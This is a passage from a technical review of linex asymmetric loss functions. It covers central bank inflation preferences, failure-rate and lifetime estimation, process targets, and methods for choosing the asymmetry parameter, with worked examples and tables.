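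The Fed's mistakes about the economy are a more serious rival explanation. Surico uses 2003 estimates of potential output, which the Fed did not have in the 1970s. The Fed believed at the time that output was much further below potential than later data indicate, and it kept interest rates low partly for that reason. Surico replies that measurement error tends to hide curvature in a regression, not create it. That is reassuring about random errors, but the Fed's errors in the 1970s were mostly in one direction. Some of the 1.11 points could therefore reflect bad information that a Fed with squared error loss would have acted on in the same way.

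Interest rates are an even poorer guide to a central bank's preferences when they are near zero. A bank that cannot cut further responds weakly to a slump whatever its preferences, and one that expects to reach that limit may cut early and hard. In *Reading between the lines*, Haavio, Heikkinen and colleagues (2024) therefore try to measure the loss directly, from how negative the bank's language is.

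### The tone of the European Central Bank

Until July 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) aimed to keep inflation "below, but close to, 2%", without specifying whether 2.5 per cent was worse than 1.5. After each policy meeting, the bank's president read a carefully drafted statement about the economy. If these statements were gloomier when the bank was more dissatisfied, their tone can serve as a proxy for its loss. Adam Shapiro and Daniel Wilson had already used this approach for the Federal Reserve.

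*Reading between the lines* (Paloviita, Haavio and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the ECB study, reports the linex estimates in most detail. Its 2021 update covers statements from 1999 to 2019. It measures tone as the number of negative words minus the number of positive words, divided by the total, using a finance dictionary adapted to central banking. For inflation, it averages the ECB staff's projections for the current and next quarters. The regression sets tone equal to a constant plus a multiple of the linex loss plus an error.

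The answer depends on the target. When Paloviita and colleagues estimate the target along with the other parameters, it comes out at about 1.7 per cent, and a does not differ significantly from zero. When they fix the target at 2 per cent, a is 1.15 and significant. An overshoot of one point is then 2.2 times as bad as an undershoot of one point. With an inflation variance of 0.83, this bank should aim for

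2 − 1.15 × 0.83/2 = 1.52 per cent,

compared with actual average inflation of 1.70 per cent. A statistical test does not reject the fixed target of 2.

Average inflation does not distinguish between these two descriptions, but the ECB's tone should help. Linex loss is lowest at the target, even though the bank aims for a lower rate, so an ECB with linex loss and a target of 2 per cent should have sounded most positive when inflation was 2 per cent. When Paloviita and colleagues group the quarters by inflation, the tone is most positive between 1.6 and 1.8 per cent. This favours a roughly symmetric loss around a lower target, though the groups are small and noisy.

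The linex result also depends on how much of each statement is analysed. Statements cover growth, credit and government budgets as well as prices, and only 18 per cent of the text concerns inflation. When Paloviita and colleagues use only that part with the quarterly projections, they find no significant asymmetry, even with the target fixed at 2 per cent. They find significant asymmetry again when they use monthly data, which give about 200 observations instead of 80.

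### Three times steeper

Haavio and colleagues extend the period to June 2021 and add a second measure of tone from FinBERT, a language model for financial text that takes context into account. They also allow for unemployment, growth, financial markets and economic uncertainty, which could make a statement gloomy even when inflation is on target. Their linex estimates again point to a stronger dislike of high inflation, and they report the same result with inflation-only text and with different sample periods.

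Their most quoted result, that the slope was about three times steeper above the target than below it, comes from a V-shaped (lin-lin) loss, so the factor of three applies to misses of every size. It is not an estimate of the linex parameter a, because under linex the ratio changes with the size of the miss. With a = 1.15, the loss above the target is 1.5 times the loss below it for misses of half a point, and reaches three times only at about 1.4 points.

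The two losses also imply different policies. A bank with the V-shaped loss should let inflation exceed the target a quarter of the time, so that undershooting is three times as likely as overshooting. This makes the 75th percentile of inflation equal to the target. With normal shocks and a variance of 0.83, the bank should aim for 1.39 per cent, which is further below the 2 per cent target than the linex bank should aim.

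In July 2021 the ECB adopted a symmetric target of 2 per cent. Haavio and colleagues compare the next 26 meetings with earlier ones and find that the slope of tone against inflation has become much flatter above the target, close to the old slope below it. A follow-up, *ECB's evolving communication and policy preferences since 2021 strategy review* (2025), also reports preliminary signs of more symmetric preferences. Inflation was above 2 per cent at nearly all of the 26 meetings, so they provide almost no evidence of how the bank now views inflation below the target.

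The flatter slope may also reflect the limits of the measure. Euro area inflation exceeded 10 per cent in late 2022, and with a = 1.15 the linex loss from an overshoot of eight points is nearly ten thousand times the loss from an overshoot of one. The share of negative words cannot rise in proportion, because it cannot exceed one. Tone may therefore track the loss well when inflation is between zero and 4 per cent but level off above that, which would make any bank look more tolerant of very high inflation than it is.

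### Benefits from undershooting

In *Asymmetries in federal reserve objectives*, Kocherlakota (2025), a former member of the Federal Reserve's policy committee, studies the committee's own projections. Several times a year, members publish their forecasts of inflation and unemployment under the policy they consider appropriate, along with the values they expect in the long run. Forecasts that stay on one side of the long-run values can indicate what the members want. Kocherlakota concludes that squared error loss describes their objectives poorly, because they behave as if overshooting either long-run goal carried an extra penalty and undershooting it brought a benefit.

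The benefit is hard to reconcile with linex loss, under which every miss is a loss and undershooting is only the less harmful kind. A simpler form fits better. Let x be inflation minus the goal, and add a cost cx to half the squared miss, where c is a positive number. Then

x²/2 + cx = (x + c)²/2 − c²/2,

which is an ordinary squared error loss centred c points below the goal. The preference looks asymmetric around the official goal and is perfectly symmetric around a lower one, much like the ECB with a target of 1.7 per cent.

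The same holds for unemployment, and the two preferences conflict because policies that lower unemployment tend to raise inflation. Kocherlakota finds that this trade-off played a key role in the Fed's choices after the 2007–2009 recession. In the simple form above, c does not depend on uncertainty, but under linex loss the gap between planned inflation and the goal should widen when the outlook is more uncertain. Comparing projections from calm and turbulent years could therefore show which form describes the policymakers better.

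## Failure rates, product lifetimes and process settings

A normal distribution is a reasonable model for inflation, which can be far above or below its target. Product lifetimes and failure rates are always positive, and their posteriors are usually skewed. Reliability analysts therefore need linex estimates for distributions other than the normal, and many also measure the error differently.

### Overstated and understated lifetimes

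Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 pumps with exponentially distributed lifetimes and a mean of 1,000 hours, and offers a warranty that lasts a tenth of the estimated mean. If the estimate is right, about 950 pumps fail under warranty. If the estimate is twice the true mean, about 1,810 fail, and the manufacturer must repair or replace the extra 860. If it is half the true mean, claims fall to about 490, but the shorter warranty may lose some sales. Hoque, Wesolowski and Khan give warranties as a case where overestimating the mean life is more serious than underestimating it, in *Observed Data Based Estimator*.

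The difference in harm between overestimating and underestimating reliability is larger when a failure can kill. Asgharzadeh and Rezaei (2009), in *The Generalized Exponential Distribution as a Lifetime Model Under Different Loss Functions*, cite the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, made after a space shuttle disaster, that managers may have overestimated the life or reliability of the solid fuel boosters. Underestimating it would have cost money and delayed flights.

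Both examples require a positive a for estimating the mean lifetime and a negative a for estimating the failure rate, because overstating a lifetime means understating the rate.

### A failure rate with a gamma posterior

Let λ be the number of failures per hour of operation. If lifetimes are exponential, λ stays constant as the product ages and the mean lifetime is 1/λ. If r failures occur in a total of T hours of operation across all units on test, the likelihood is proportional to λ^r·exp(−λT). With a prior proportional to 1/λ, the posterior is a gamma distribution with shape α = r and rate β = T. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1)·exp(−βλ), its mean is α/β and its variance is α/β².

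Multiplying this density by exp(−aλ) has the same effect as replacing β with β + a in the exponent. The expectation in the general formula for the Bayes estimate is therefore E[exp(−aλ)] = (1 + a/β)^(−α), and the estimate is

d* = (α/a) log(1 + a/β).

With ten failures in 1,000 hours, the posterior mean is 0.0100 per hour. The linex estimates are below, beside those from the normal formula, which subtracts a/2 times the variance from the mean.

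| a, in hours | Linex estimate, per hour | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0091 | 0.0090 |
| −200 | 0.0112 | 0.0110 |
| −900 | 0.0256 | 0.0145 |
| −990 | 0.0465 | 0.0150 |

At a = −200, the normal formula is accurate enough for most purposes, and reporting the posterior mean raises the expected loss by about 13 per cent. As a approaches −1,000, the exact estimate grows without limit, while the normal formula hardly changes.

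The formula requires a to be greater than −β. At high failure rates, the posterior density falls roughly like exp(−βλ), while the loss from understating the rate grows like exp(|a|λ). If |a| is at least β, the density falls too slowly to offset the loss, and every estimate has an infinite expected loss. Whether a meets the requirement depends on the amount of testing. One failure in 100 hours also gives a posterior mean of 0.0100, but an engineer with a = −200 then needs more than 100 further hours of testing, or a prior that makes high rates less likely, to get a usable estimate.

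### What happens when the unit changes

Authors often state a without units, which is risky for failure rates. Suppose two engineers share the data above and both use a = 1. One measures the rate per hour and gets 0.0100, almost exactly the posterior mean. The other measures it per thousand hours, so β is 1, the posterior mean is 10 and the estimate is 10·log 2 = 6.93, or 0.0069 per hour. With a = −1, the first engineer still gets 0.0100, but the second has an infinite expected loss.

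Converting a along with the unit removes this discrepancy. Using the same a for different products is a harder problem, because the plain linex loss assigns the same error the same penalty whatever the true failure rate. An error of 0.001 per hour is a tenth of the failure rate in the example, but ten times the rate of a component that fails once in 10,000 hours.

### Linex loss on the relative error

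Basu and Ebrahimi (1991), in *Bayesian approach to life testing and reliability estimation using asymmetric loss function*, replaced the error in the linex loss with the relative error, d/θ − 1, where d is the estimate and θ the true value. An estimate that is 20 per cent too high then has the same loss for a light bulb as for a turbine, and the parameter a has no units.

Prakash and Singh (2010), in *Bayesian Shrinkage Estimation in a Class of Life Testing Distribution*, give the Bayes estimate of a mean lifetime under this loss. To derive it, write the mean lifetime as θ = 1/λ, so that the relative error is dλ − 1. The expected loss is lowest when

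E[λ·exp(adλ)] = exp(a)·E[λ].

For a gamma posterior, the left side is E[λ]·(1 − ad/β)^(−α−1), and solving for d gives

d = (β/a)(1 − exp(−a/(α + 1))).

With ten failures in 1,000 hours, the linex estimate is 86.9 hours for a = 1 and 95.2 hours for a = −1. Both are below the observed average of 100 hours and the posterior mean lifetime of 111 hours, although a negative a should favour high estimates. This is because a lifetime estimate can be at most 100 per cent too low but any percentage too high, so squared relative error already favours low estimates and gives 90.9 hours here. The linex estimate reaches the posterior mean when a is about −4.3.

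The same formula has a classical justification. When a = 1 and the test runs until ten units have failed, 86.9 per cent of the observed average lifetime has the lowest linex risk of any fixed multiple. This multiplier plays the same role as the constant added when estimating a normal mean. Prakash and Singh's expressions give the adjusted estimate a risk of 0.0441, compared with 0.0551 for the observed average.

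Prakash and Singh also centre the prior on a guess at the mean lifetime. With ten failures, a = 1 and their strongest prior, the resulting estimator has a tenth of the risk of their comparison estimator if the guess is right, but 1.7 times its risk if the guess is 50 per cent too high. They say the method is better for all the values they tried when the prior is above a certain strength, but these figures from their own table contradict that.

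Relative error suits failure rates less well. With a gamma posterior and a positive a, the expected loss is infinite for every positive estimate d, because d/λ grows without limit as λ approaches zero. With a negative a, the expected loss is finite, but large overestimates are penalized more than large underestimates, which is the opposite of what an engineer worried about understating failure rates would want. At a = −1, reporting a tenth of the true rate gives a loss of 0.56, while reporting ten times the true rate gives 8.0.

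### Linex loss on the logarithm

The other repair is to define the error as log d − log θ, which is log(d/θ). Since exp(a·log(d/θ)) equals (d/θ)^a, the linex loss becomes

b((d/θ)^a − a·log(d/θ) − 1).

This is the general entropy loss, which Xiong and Gui (2021), in *Classical and Bayesian Inference of an Exponentiated Half-Logistic Distribution*, treat as a separate alternative to linex. When a = b = 1, it is d/θ − log(d/θ) − 1, known as Stein's loss or entropy loss.

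The two repairs agree for small percentage errors and differ greatly for large ones. With b = 1 the losses are as follows.

| Estimate ÷ truth | Relative error, a = 1 | Logarithm, a = 1 | Relative error, a = −1 | Logarithm, a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.307 | 1.40 | 0.560 | 6.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.193 | 0.149 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 0.718 | 0.307 | 0.368 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 8,093 | 6.70 | 8.00 | 1.40 |

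When the error is measured on a log scale, changing the sign of a exactly swaps the losses from overestimating and underestimating by the same factor. The exponential branch also grows much more slowly. At a = 1, the loss is roughly proportional to the estimate when the estimate is far too high.

The Bayes estimate follows from the general formula, with log θ in place of θ:

d = (E[θ^(−a)])^(−1/a).

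At a = −1 this is the posterior mean, so someone who reports the posterior mean of a positive quantity acts as if underestimating it is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. For the gamma posterior, a = 1 gives (α − 1)/β, which Asgharzadeh and Rezaei also derive. In the example, the estimate is 0.0090 per hour at a = 1, 0.0100 at a = −1 and 0.0119 at a = −5. The expected loss is finite whenever a is less than α, so an engineer worried about understating the failure rate can use any negative a, however short the test.

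This version also gives consistent estimates of rates and lifetimes. Estimating the lifetime with the opposite sign of a gives exactly the reciprocal of the estimated rate, because log(1/λ) = −log λ. Under relative error, two engineers with the same data and penalties could report a rate and a lifetime that are not reciprocals.

Ramirez and Kreinovich, in *Why LINEX (Linear Exponential) Loss Functions?*, give a mathematical argument that helps explain the difference. Moving the zero point of x turns any combination of a constant, x and exp(ax) into another combination of the same three. Quadratic functions have the same property, and linex is the simplest non-quadratic function that keeps it. For a positive quantity, changing the unit matters more than moving the zero point. If x is the logarithm of the quantity, a change of unit becomes a shift, and the argument leads to the general entropy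 loss instead. Neither version shows that real costs follow either curve.

The choice of loss also affects estimates of a variance, such as the variability of a machine's output. In Mondal and Patra (2024), *Improved estimation of the positive powers ordered restricted standard deviation*, the best multiple of the sum of squared deviations depends on the loss. With ten normal measurements, the best estimate under Stein's loss divides the sum by 9, which gives the usual unbiased sample variance. Under relative-error linex, it divides the sum by about 12 when a = 1 and about 10 when a = −1.

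### Guarantee times

Some products cannot fail before a certain age, called the guarantee time. In the two-parameter exponential distribution, a lifetime is the guarantee time plus an exponentially distributed amount whose mean is the scale parameter. The 2025 paper *Estimating location parameters of several exponential distributions with ordered restriction* estimates the guarantee time under linex loss, with the error divided by the scale parameter.

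The maximum likelihood estimate is the shortest observed lifetime, which is always too high. If n units have failed and T is the total time by which the other lifetimes exceed the shortest, the paper's best estimate of the form "shortest lifetime plus a multiple of T" uses the multiple

(1/a)(1 − (n/(n − a))^(1/n)),

provided n is greater than a. Suppose five units last 120, 150, 200, 260 and 370 hours, so T is 500. With a = 1 the multiple is −0.0456 and the estimated guarantee time is 97 hours. With a = −1 it is 102 hours, still well below 120.

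For samples of five, this correction lowers the risk by about 44 per cent when a = 1 and 37 per cent when a = −1. Under squared error loss, the corresponding correction lowers the risk by 40 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from removing an obvious bias, and the asymmetry of the loss adds little.

In the same paper, knowing which of two products has the larger scale lowers the risk by at most about a further 4.5 per cent for a between −1 and 1. Knowing which has the longer guarantee time can help much more. With five observations per product and known scales of 1 and 1.5, it roughly halves the risk for the product with the shorter guarantee time when the two times differ by 0.1. The reduction is 19 to 25 per cent at a difference of 0.4 and below 1 per cent at 1.4. It is larger when the times are close because the product with the longer guarantee time then often has the earliest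 failure, which puts a lower ceiling on the other product's guarantee time.

### Setting a machine

A manufacturer can also use linex loss to choose a target for a process. Ramirez and Kreinovich cite a practical example from 2007, a paper in which Chang and Hung applied it to "determining the optimum process parameters". Ramirez and Kreinovich illustrate the asymmetry with a refrigerator, where being too cold rarely does harm but being too warm can spoil the food.

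In the simplest case, the temperature is normally distributed around the setting, and the formula for a central bank's planned inflation also gives the best setting. If the ideal temperature is 4 °C, the standard deviation is 1 °C and a = 1 per degree, the best setting is 3.5 °C, with an expected loss of 0.5b.

The scale parameter b matters when the manufacturer considers buying better equipment. A thermostat that halves the standard deviation moves the best setting to 3.875 °C and lowers the expected loss to 0.125b. If b is $10 a year, the better thermostat is worth up to $3.75 a year.

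Linex loss is less useful for detecting a change in a process. In *Adaptive EWMA control chart using Bayesian approach under ranked set sampling schemes*, Khan, Noor-ul-Amin and colleagues (2023) use linex estimates in a control chart, which tracks a process over time and raises an alarm when the plotted value crosses a limit. They apply the chart to a baking step in semiconductor production. They write the loss with truth minus estimate in the exponent but use the estimator for the opposite convention, so the correction goes in the wrong direction. With normal data and a known variance, the correction moves every estimate from samples of the same size by the same amount, so a chart whose limits move with it raises the same alarms as it would without the correction.

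Rodrigues's *Inference for the software reliability using asymmetric loss functions* uses linex loss to derive a rule for when to stop debugging a program. The loss matches the decision better here because the direction of the error has a clear practical meaning. Stopping too early leaves faults for users to find, while stopping too late wastes programmers' time.

### Estimates for arbitrary values of a

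Many reliability papers choose two or three values of *a* without cost data, calculate the estimates and compare them by mean squared error. Das, Tripathi and Kayal (2026), in *Optimal Designs in Multicomponent Stress-Strength Reliability for the Unit Generalized Rayleigh Distribution*, study systems that work as long as enough of their components can withstand a shared stress. In their simulations, Bayes estimates mostly have lower mean squared errors than maximum likelihood estimates when the priors are centred on the true parameter values, but engineers with real data cannot count on having such priors.

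Das and colleagues also estimate the reliability of a system that needs three of its six components, using published failure times. With the full data and a likelihood-based posterior, the estimate is 0.681 under squared error loss, 0.678 under linex loss with a = −0.5, and 0.684 under linex loss with a = 0.5. The two linex figures appear to be swapped, since a positive a should lower the estimate. A swap would matter little, because the estimates differ by far less than the width of the 95 per cent interval, which runs from 0.47 to 0.87.

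The linex estimates are so close together because a is tiny for a quantity between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, overstating the reliability by 0.1 is only about 3 per cent worse than understating it by 0.1. An engineer who considered it twice as bad would need an a of about 10. The normal formula would then put the estimate near 0.63, a large enough difference that the engineer might act on it.

A more basic problem is that Xiong and Gui rank the estimates by mean squared error. They try a = 0.5 and a = 1 for linex, and −0.5 and 0.5 for general entropy loss, and conclude that the general entropy estimates perform best. But mean squared error treats over- and underestimates alike, so it cannot show which estimate is best for someone who considers one worse than the other.

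The failure rate example shows how misleading such a ranking can be. Suppose a test runs until the tenth failure and takes T hours in total. The posterior mean, 10/T, is on average 11 per cent higher than the true rate. The estimate from Stein's loss, 9/T, has a mean squared error 25 per cent lower than that of the posterior mean, whatever the true rate is. A ranking by mean squared error therefore favours 9/T because it corrects the upward bias, even if the engineer's main fear is understating the failure rate.

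Asgharzadeh and Rezaei's simulations confirm this for a parameter with the same kind of posterior. With samples of ten and a prior proportional to 1/θ, the estimate from Stein's loss has a mean squared error of 0.343, again about 25 per cent lower than the posterior mean's 0.460. With informative priors, the ranking depends on the prior.

| Average true value | Average posterior mean | Average estimate, Stein's loss | Mean squared error, posterior mean | Mean squared error, Stein's loss |
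|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | 1.68 | 1.55 | 0.173 | 0.146 |
| 1.45 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 0.143 | 0.165 |

Stein's loss lowers the estimate in both rows. This helps in the first row, where the posterior mean is too high, and hurts in the second, where it is already too low.

Reporting several values of a is useful when they cover a realistic range of costs and the decision might change within that range. Authors who have no cost data can publish the posterior instead. For the failure rate in the example, the posterior is specified by two numbers, α and β, which readers can use to calculate an estimate that suits their own costs.

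## Choosing the degree of asymmetry and the form of the loss

An analyst can set the asymmetry parameter *a* in four ways. The analyst can ask a decision maker what errors cost, as Cain and Janssen did, or infer *a* from past decisions, as Capistrán and Timmermann did with inflation forecasts. The analyst can also fit *a* to data with the rest of a model, or assume a value, as many reliability papers do. Only the first two methods use information about anyone's losses from errors, and the second mixes those losses with beliefs.

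### Asking about two errors of the same size

The simplest elicitation needs one comparison. Pick an error size s and ask how many times worse it is to be s too high than s too low. If the answer is r, then *a* is the solution of

(exp(as) − as − 1) / (exp(−as) + as − 1) = r.

The equation for *a* has to be solved numerically, but a ≈ 1.5·log(r)/s is within 1 per cent of the answer for ratios up to 3 and within 4 per cent at a ratio of 10. When underestimates cost more than overestimates of the same size, r is below 1 and *a* is negative. If an error of +10 costs twice as much as one of −10, *a* is about 0.104. The scale parameter b can then be set from the cost of a single error. With this *a* and b = 1, an error of +10 has a loss of 0.781, so if that error costs $500, b is $640.

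Some linex curve fits any single answer, so checking whether linex is the right form takes a further question. With a = 0.104, an error of +20 should be 6.2 times as bad as one of +10. Under lin-lin loss it would be twice as bad, and under asymmetric quadratic loss four times. Another check is to compare an overestimate with an underestimate of the same size. Under linex, the overestimate should be 1.4 times as bad for errors of 5 and 4.1 times as bad for errors of 20, while under the other two losses it would be twice as bad at any size.

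The first question should use an error of about one standard deviation. Cain and Janssen's fitted *a* depended mostly on errors that almost never happen, and their agent then found the adjustment small.

### Turning the answer into a percentile

Most people would find a value such as 0.104 per unit hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it to a quantile. If the posterior is normal with standard deviation σ, the linex estimate is aσ/2 standard deviations below the mean. This is the Φ(−aσ/2) quantile, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When aσ = 1, the estimate is at about the 31st percentile, and the decision maker can judge whether an estimate that is too low 69 per cent of the time is acceptable.

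Under lin-lin loss, the best estimate is the quantile at level 1/(1 + r), a level that does not depend on σ. The table compares the losses for a normal posterior when the decision maker gives the ratio r for errors of size s.

| Ratio r | as | Linex percentile, σ = s | Linex percentile, σ = 2s | Lin-lin percentile | Asymmetric quadratic percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 38 | 27 | 40 | 44 |
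| 2 | 1.04 | 30 | 15 | 33 | 39 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 21 | 5 | 25 | 33 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 12 | 0.9 | 17 | 26 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 5 | 0.04 | 9 | 18 |

When the asymmetry is set by comparing errors of one standard deviation, linex and lin-lin loss give similar estimates for moderate ratios. Doubling the uncertainty greatly changes the percentile at which the linex estimate falls but leaves the lin-lin percentile unchanged. Lin-lin loss therefore suits someone who wants the same chance of an overestimate in every case.

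*Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* instead starts with a percentile and derives *a* from it. After the floods of February 2022 in eastern Australia, the head of the country's insurance council said that typically 3 per cent of disaster spending goes on prevention and planning and 97 per cent on cleaning up. The paper therefore suggests forecasting a river's crest at the 97th percentile. For a normal distribution this is 1.88 standard deviations above the mean, so −aσ/2 = 1.88 and a = −3.76/σ.

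The calculation is quick, but shares of spending are not the costs of forecast errors. Under lin-lin loss, the 97th percentile is the right estimate if each centimetre of underprediction costs 32 times as much as a centimetre of overprediction, and total spending on levees and repairs does not establish that ratio. The formula also makes *a* depend on the uncertainty of the forecast. If better rainfall data cut the standard deviation of the crest forecast from 0.5 to 0.25 metres, *a* would go from −7.5 to −15 per metre, although a metre of unexpected water would do the same damage as before. Recalculating *a* for every forecast keeps the estimate at the 97th percentile, but lin-lin loss gives that percentile directly.

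### Inferring costs from forecasts

When the decision maker can't be interviewed, past forecasts are the next best evidence of their loss function. *Estimating loss functions of experts* (Franses, Legerstee and Paap, 2016) studies a pharmaceutical company whose software forecasts monthly sales from past sales. A local expert in each of 35 countries then changes the forecasts. The data cover 1,038 products and 24,897 forecasts between 2004 and 2006.

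An expert may forecast too high because of a mistaken belief or because running out of stock is worse than holding too much. Franses and colleagues separate the two by comparing products, assuming that a mistaken belief adds the same number of units to every forecast. Asymmetric costs add more for products whose sales are hard to predict, in proportion to the standard deviation under lin-lin loss and to the variance under linex loss. They can therefore estimate both effects by regressing the forecast errors on a constant and the relevant measure of spread, with each observation divided by the product's standard deviation.

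Under lin-lin loss, 26 of the 35 experts show significant asymmetry at the 10 per cent level, and all 26 treat underprediction as worse than overprediction. On average, they behave as if a forecast that is too low is 1.40 times as bad as one that is too high by the same amount, which corresponds to forecasting the 58th percentile. Thirteen experts also have a significant constant bias.

The separation depends on assuming that mistaken beliefs shift the forecast by the same number of packs for every drug, rare or common. An optimistic expert probably overestimates sales by a percentage instead. If the standard deviation is 12 per cent of each product's average sales, overestimating every product by 2.5 per cent would be indistinguishable from a cost ratio of 1.40, and the regression would attribute all the optimism to costs.

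Linex also has difficulty here because a single *a* must suit products of very different sizes. With a = −0.001 per pack, the shift is 500 packs for a product with a standard deviation of 1,000, but only 0.05 packs for one with a standard deviation of 10. An expert who worries about stock running out is unlikely to ignore the smaller product, so lin-lin is the more plausible description of these experts.

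An asymmetry inferred from forecasts can also reflect an advantage unrelated to accuracy. Gu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions*, cite Tsuchiya's estimates from forecasts of Japan's economic growth, which imply that the Japanese government treats underprediction as 2.3 times as bad as overprediction, and the International Monetary Fund as 1.9 times as bad. Gu and colleagues point out that a government has a motive to forecast high growth because it makes projected deficits smaller. But the Fund does not run Japan's budget, and its ratio is similar. Growth that was lower than both forecasters expected would explain the two figures equally well.

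### Whether residuals can reveal costs

Suppose two assessors fit the same least squares regression to the same house sales, but one faces frequent appeals and the other faces none. Their residuals are identical, so analyzing the residuals cannot reveal how their costs differ. A published forecast at least reflects a choice that someone made with the consequences in mind.

Tsionas estimates *a* from residuals to describe the distribution of the errors, not the loss they cause. He expects most applied researchers to set *a* in advance.

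In machine learning, *a* is often a tuning parameter. Wang, Yu and Ma (2022), in *Capped Linex Metric Twin Support Vector Machine for Robust Classification*, use a version of linex to train a classifier that sorts cases into two groups. They choose the parameters by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest, and measure success by the share of cases classified correctly. That is reasonable for their purpose, but this measure counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the chosen *a* does not reflect which kind is worse.

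### Home values in New Jersey

Dixit, Holan and Wikle predict home values for areas of New Jersey in *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data*. They list three existing ways to choose *a*: asking experts, minimizing expected linex loss over a grid of values, and settling on reasonable values beforehand. They argue that each can work in its own setting, but that none gives a user guidance on choosing *a* for a new purpose.

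Minimizing the loss over *a* cannot work, because changing *a* changes the measure of loss as well as the prediction. With a normal distribution, the smallest expected loss is ba²v/2, where v is the predictive variance. If b and v are both 1, this is 0.5 at a = 1, 0.005 at a = 0.1 and 0.00005 at a = 0.01. Minimization therefore always selects the value closest to zero, however serious the errors are. Setting b = 1/a² gives small errors about the same loss for every *a*, but the smallest expected loss is then v/2 whatever the value of *a*, so minimization cannot distinguish between values.

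Dixit and colleagues instead adapt a rule from *Regression models using the LINEX loss to predict lower bounds* (Jayasinghe, Ellingson and Prematilake, 2022). The models in that paper predict how many points a computer needs to trace the outline of an object. Extra points waste computing time, but too few distort the shape, which is the more serious error. The rule chooses *a* by a criterion called the power ratio instead of by the size of the loss, so *a* does not automatically end at zero.

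In New Jersey, the study uses a = −0.6 and a = −1.1, which penalize undervaluation more than overvaluation. On average, the predictions reach the 85th percentile of the predictive distribution with a = −0.6 and the 99th with a = −1.1. By the normal formula, undervaluing by one standard deviation incurs about 4 times the loss of overvaluing by the same amount at the 85th percentile, and 27 times at the 99th. A ratio of 4 might suit an owner who fears selling too cheaply. A prediction that exceeds the true value 99 times in 100 is an upper limit on what homes are worth, and few people would want it as a valuation.

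Using the wrong loss can greatly increase the expected loss at these values. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* distinguishes the "working" loss that an analyst uses from the "true" loss, and measures inefficiency by comparing expected losses. Suppose the predictive distribution is normal. If the true loss is linex and the analyst reports the mean, the expected loss is 3.5 times the minimum for the 85th percentile and more than 4,000 times the minimum for the 99th. If the true loss is squared error and the analyst reports the linex prediction, the expected loss is 2.1 times the minimum for the 85th percentile and 6.4 times for the 99th. The figure of 4,000 is weak support for the linex prediction because it depends on assuming a = −1.1.

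### Comparing the values of a

The units of *a* vary by application, but aσ is dimensionless. The table uses the normal formula throughout and gives the ratio of the larger loss to the smaller for errors of one standard deviation in either direction.

| Application | Source of a | aσ | Loss ratio | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cain and Janssen's typical house | Interview | 0.18 | 1.1 | 46 |
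| Inflation forecasters before 1982, a = 1 | Forecasts | 1.5 | 2.8 | 23 |
| European Central Bank, 2 per cent target | Tone of statements | 1.05 | 2.0 | 30 |
| New Jersey, a = −0.6 | Power ratio | −2.1 | 4.1 | 85 |
| New Jersey, a = −1.1 | Power ratio | −4.7 | 27 | 99 |
| River crest | Shares of spending | −3.8 | 14 | 97 |
| System reliability, a = 0.5 | Assumption | 0.05 | 1.03 | 49 |

The only value from an interview is among the smallest, and the two methods that involve no decision maker give the largest. Costs surely differ between floods and house sales, but a river forecaster and a home valuer should still be suspicious of ratios of 14 and 27 that no decision maker has stated.

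A decision maker can often give only a range for *a*. *Loss robustness measure* (Harrouche, Fellag and Atil, 2024) describes work by Dey and colleagues that uses minimax regret to choose among linex losses. Regret is the extra expected loss from acting on the wrong *a*, and the method picks the estimate whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the posterior is normal with a standard deviation of 1, *a* lies between 0.5 and 2, and b = 1/a². The minimum expected loss is then 0.5 for every *a*.

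| Shift | Regret if a = 0.5 | Regret if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25, right for a = 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.65 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −1, right for a = 2 | 0.25 | 0 |

With a shift of −0.65, the expected loss is never more than about 15 per cent above the minimum, even though the largest *a* in the range is four times the smallest. The choice of *b* matters here because it determines how regrets under different values of *a* compare, whereas it does not affect the best estimate when *a* is known.

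### Arguments for the exponential form

Ramirez and Kreinovich argue that linex is the simplest non-quadratic loss whose form stays the same when the zero point of x changes. Their proof considers combinations of three smooth functions. If moving the zero point always gives another combination of the same three, the slope of each function must also be such a combination. Such functions are combinations of terms of the form xᵏ·exp(λx). When every λ is zero, the three functions are 1, x and x². Making one λ nonzero gives 1, x and exp(λx). Requiring the loss to be zero at zero error, and lowest there, then gives the linex formula.

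The argument depends on treating this as the simplest change. A loss that grows exponentially on both sides at different rates is a combination of 1, exp(λx) and exp(−μx) and passes the same test. It is also unclear why the zero point should be free to move, since an error of zero has a special meaning.

The property has a practical use, though. Because averaging over noise leaves the shape of the loss unchanged, missing the best shift by e adds exactly the linex loss of e to the risk.

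The other argument comes from exponential utility, whose certainty equivalent is the linex estimate. Economists and engineers also know the formula as the entropic risk measure, λ·log E[exp(X/λ)]. Setting X = −θ and λ = 1/a gives minus the linex estimate. The documentation for *ROL::LogExponentialQuadrangle*, in the numerical software library Trilinos, describes this measure as convex, monotonic and translation equivariant. In a house valuation, translation equivariance means that adding a garage worth exactly $10,000 raises the estimate by exactly $10,000. Every loss that depends only on the error gives estimates with this property, but among certainty equivalents only the mean and the exponential one have it.

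If a buyer has exponential utility, the buyer's attitude to gambles determines *a*. A buyer who pays d for a house worth an uncertain θ ends up with θ − d, and the highest acceptable price is the linex estimate of θ. If the buyer values an even chance of $20,000 or nothing at $9,000, *a* is about 0.00002 per dollar, and the highest price the buyer would pay for Cain and Janssen's typical house is about $700 below its mean.

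A well-known weakness of exponential utility is that wealth does not affect how much a person would pay to avoid a given risk. A millionaire and a person with no savings who share the same *a* would pay the same amount, and neither would take more risk after an inheritance. The argument also applies only to people who bear the gain or loss themselves. A tax assessor does not buy the houses, so the assessor's attitude to risk is irrelevant to the cost of an appeal.

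### Rare large errors

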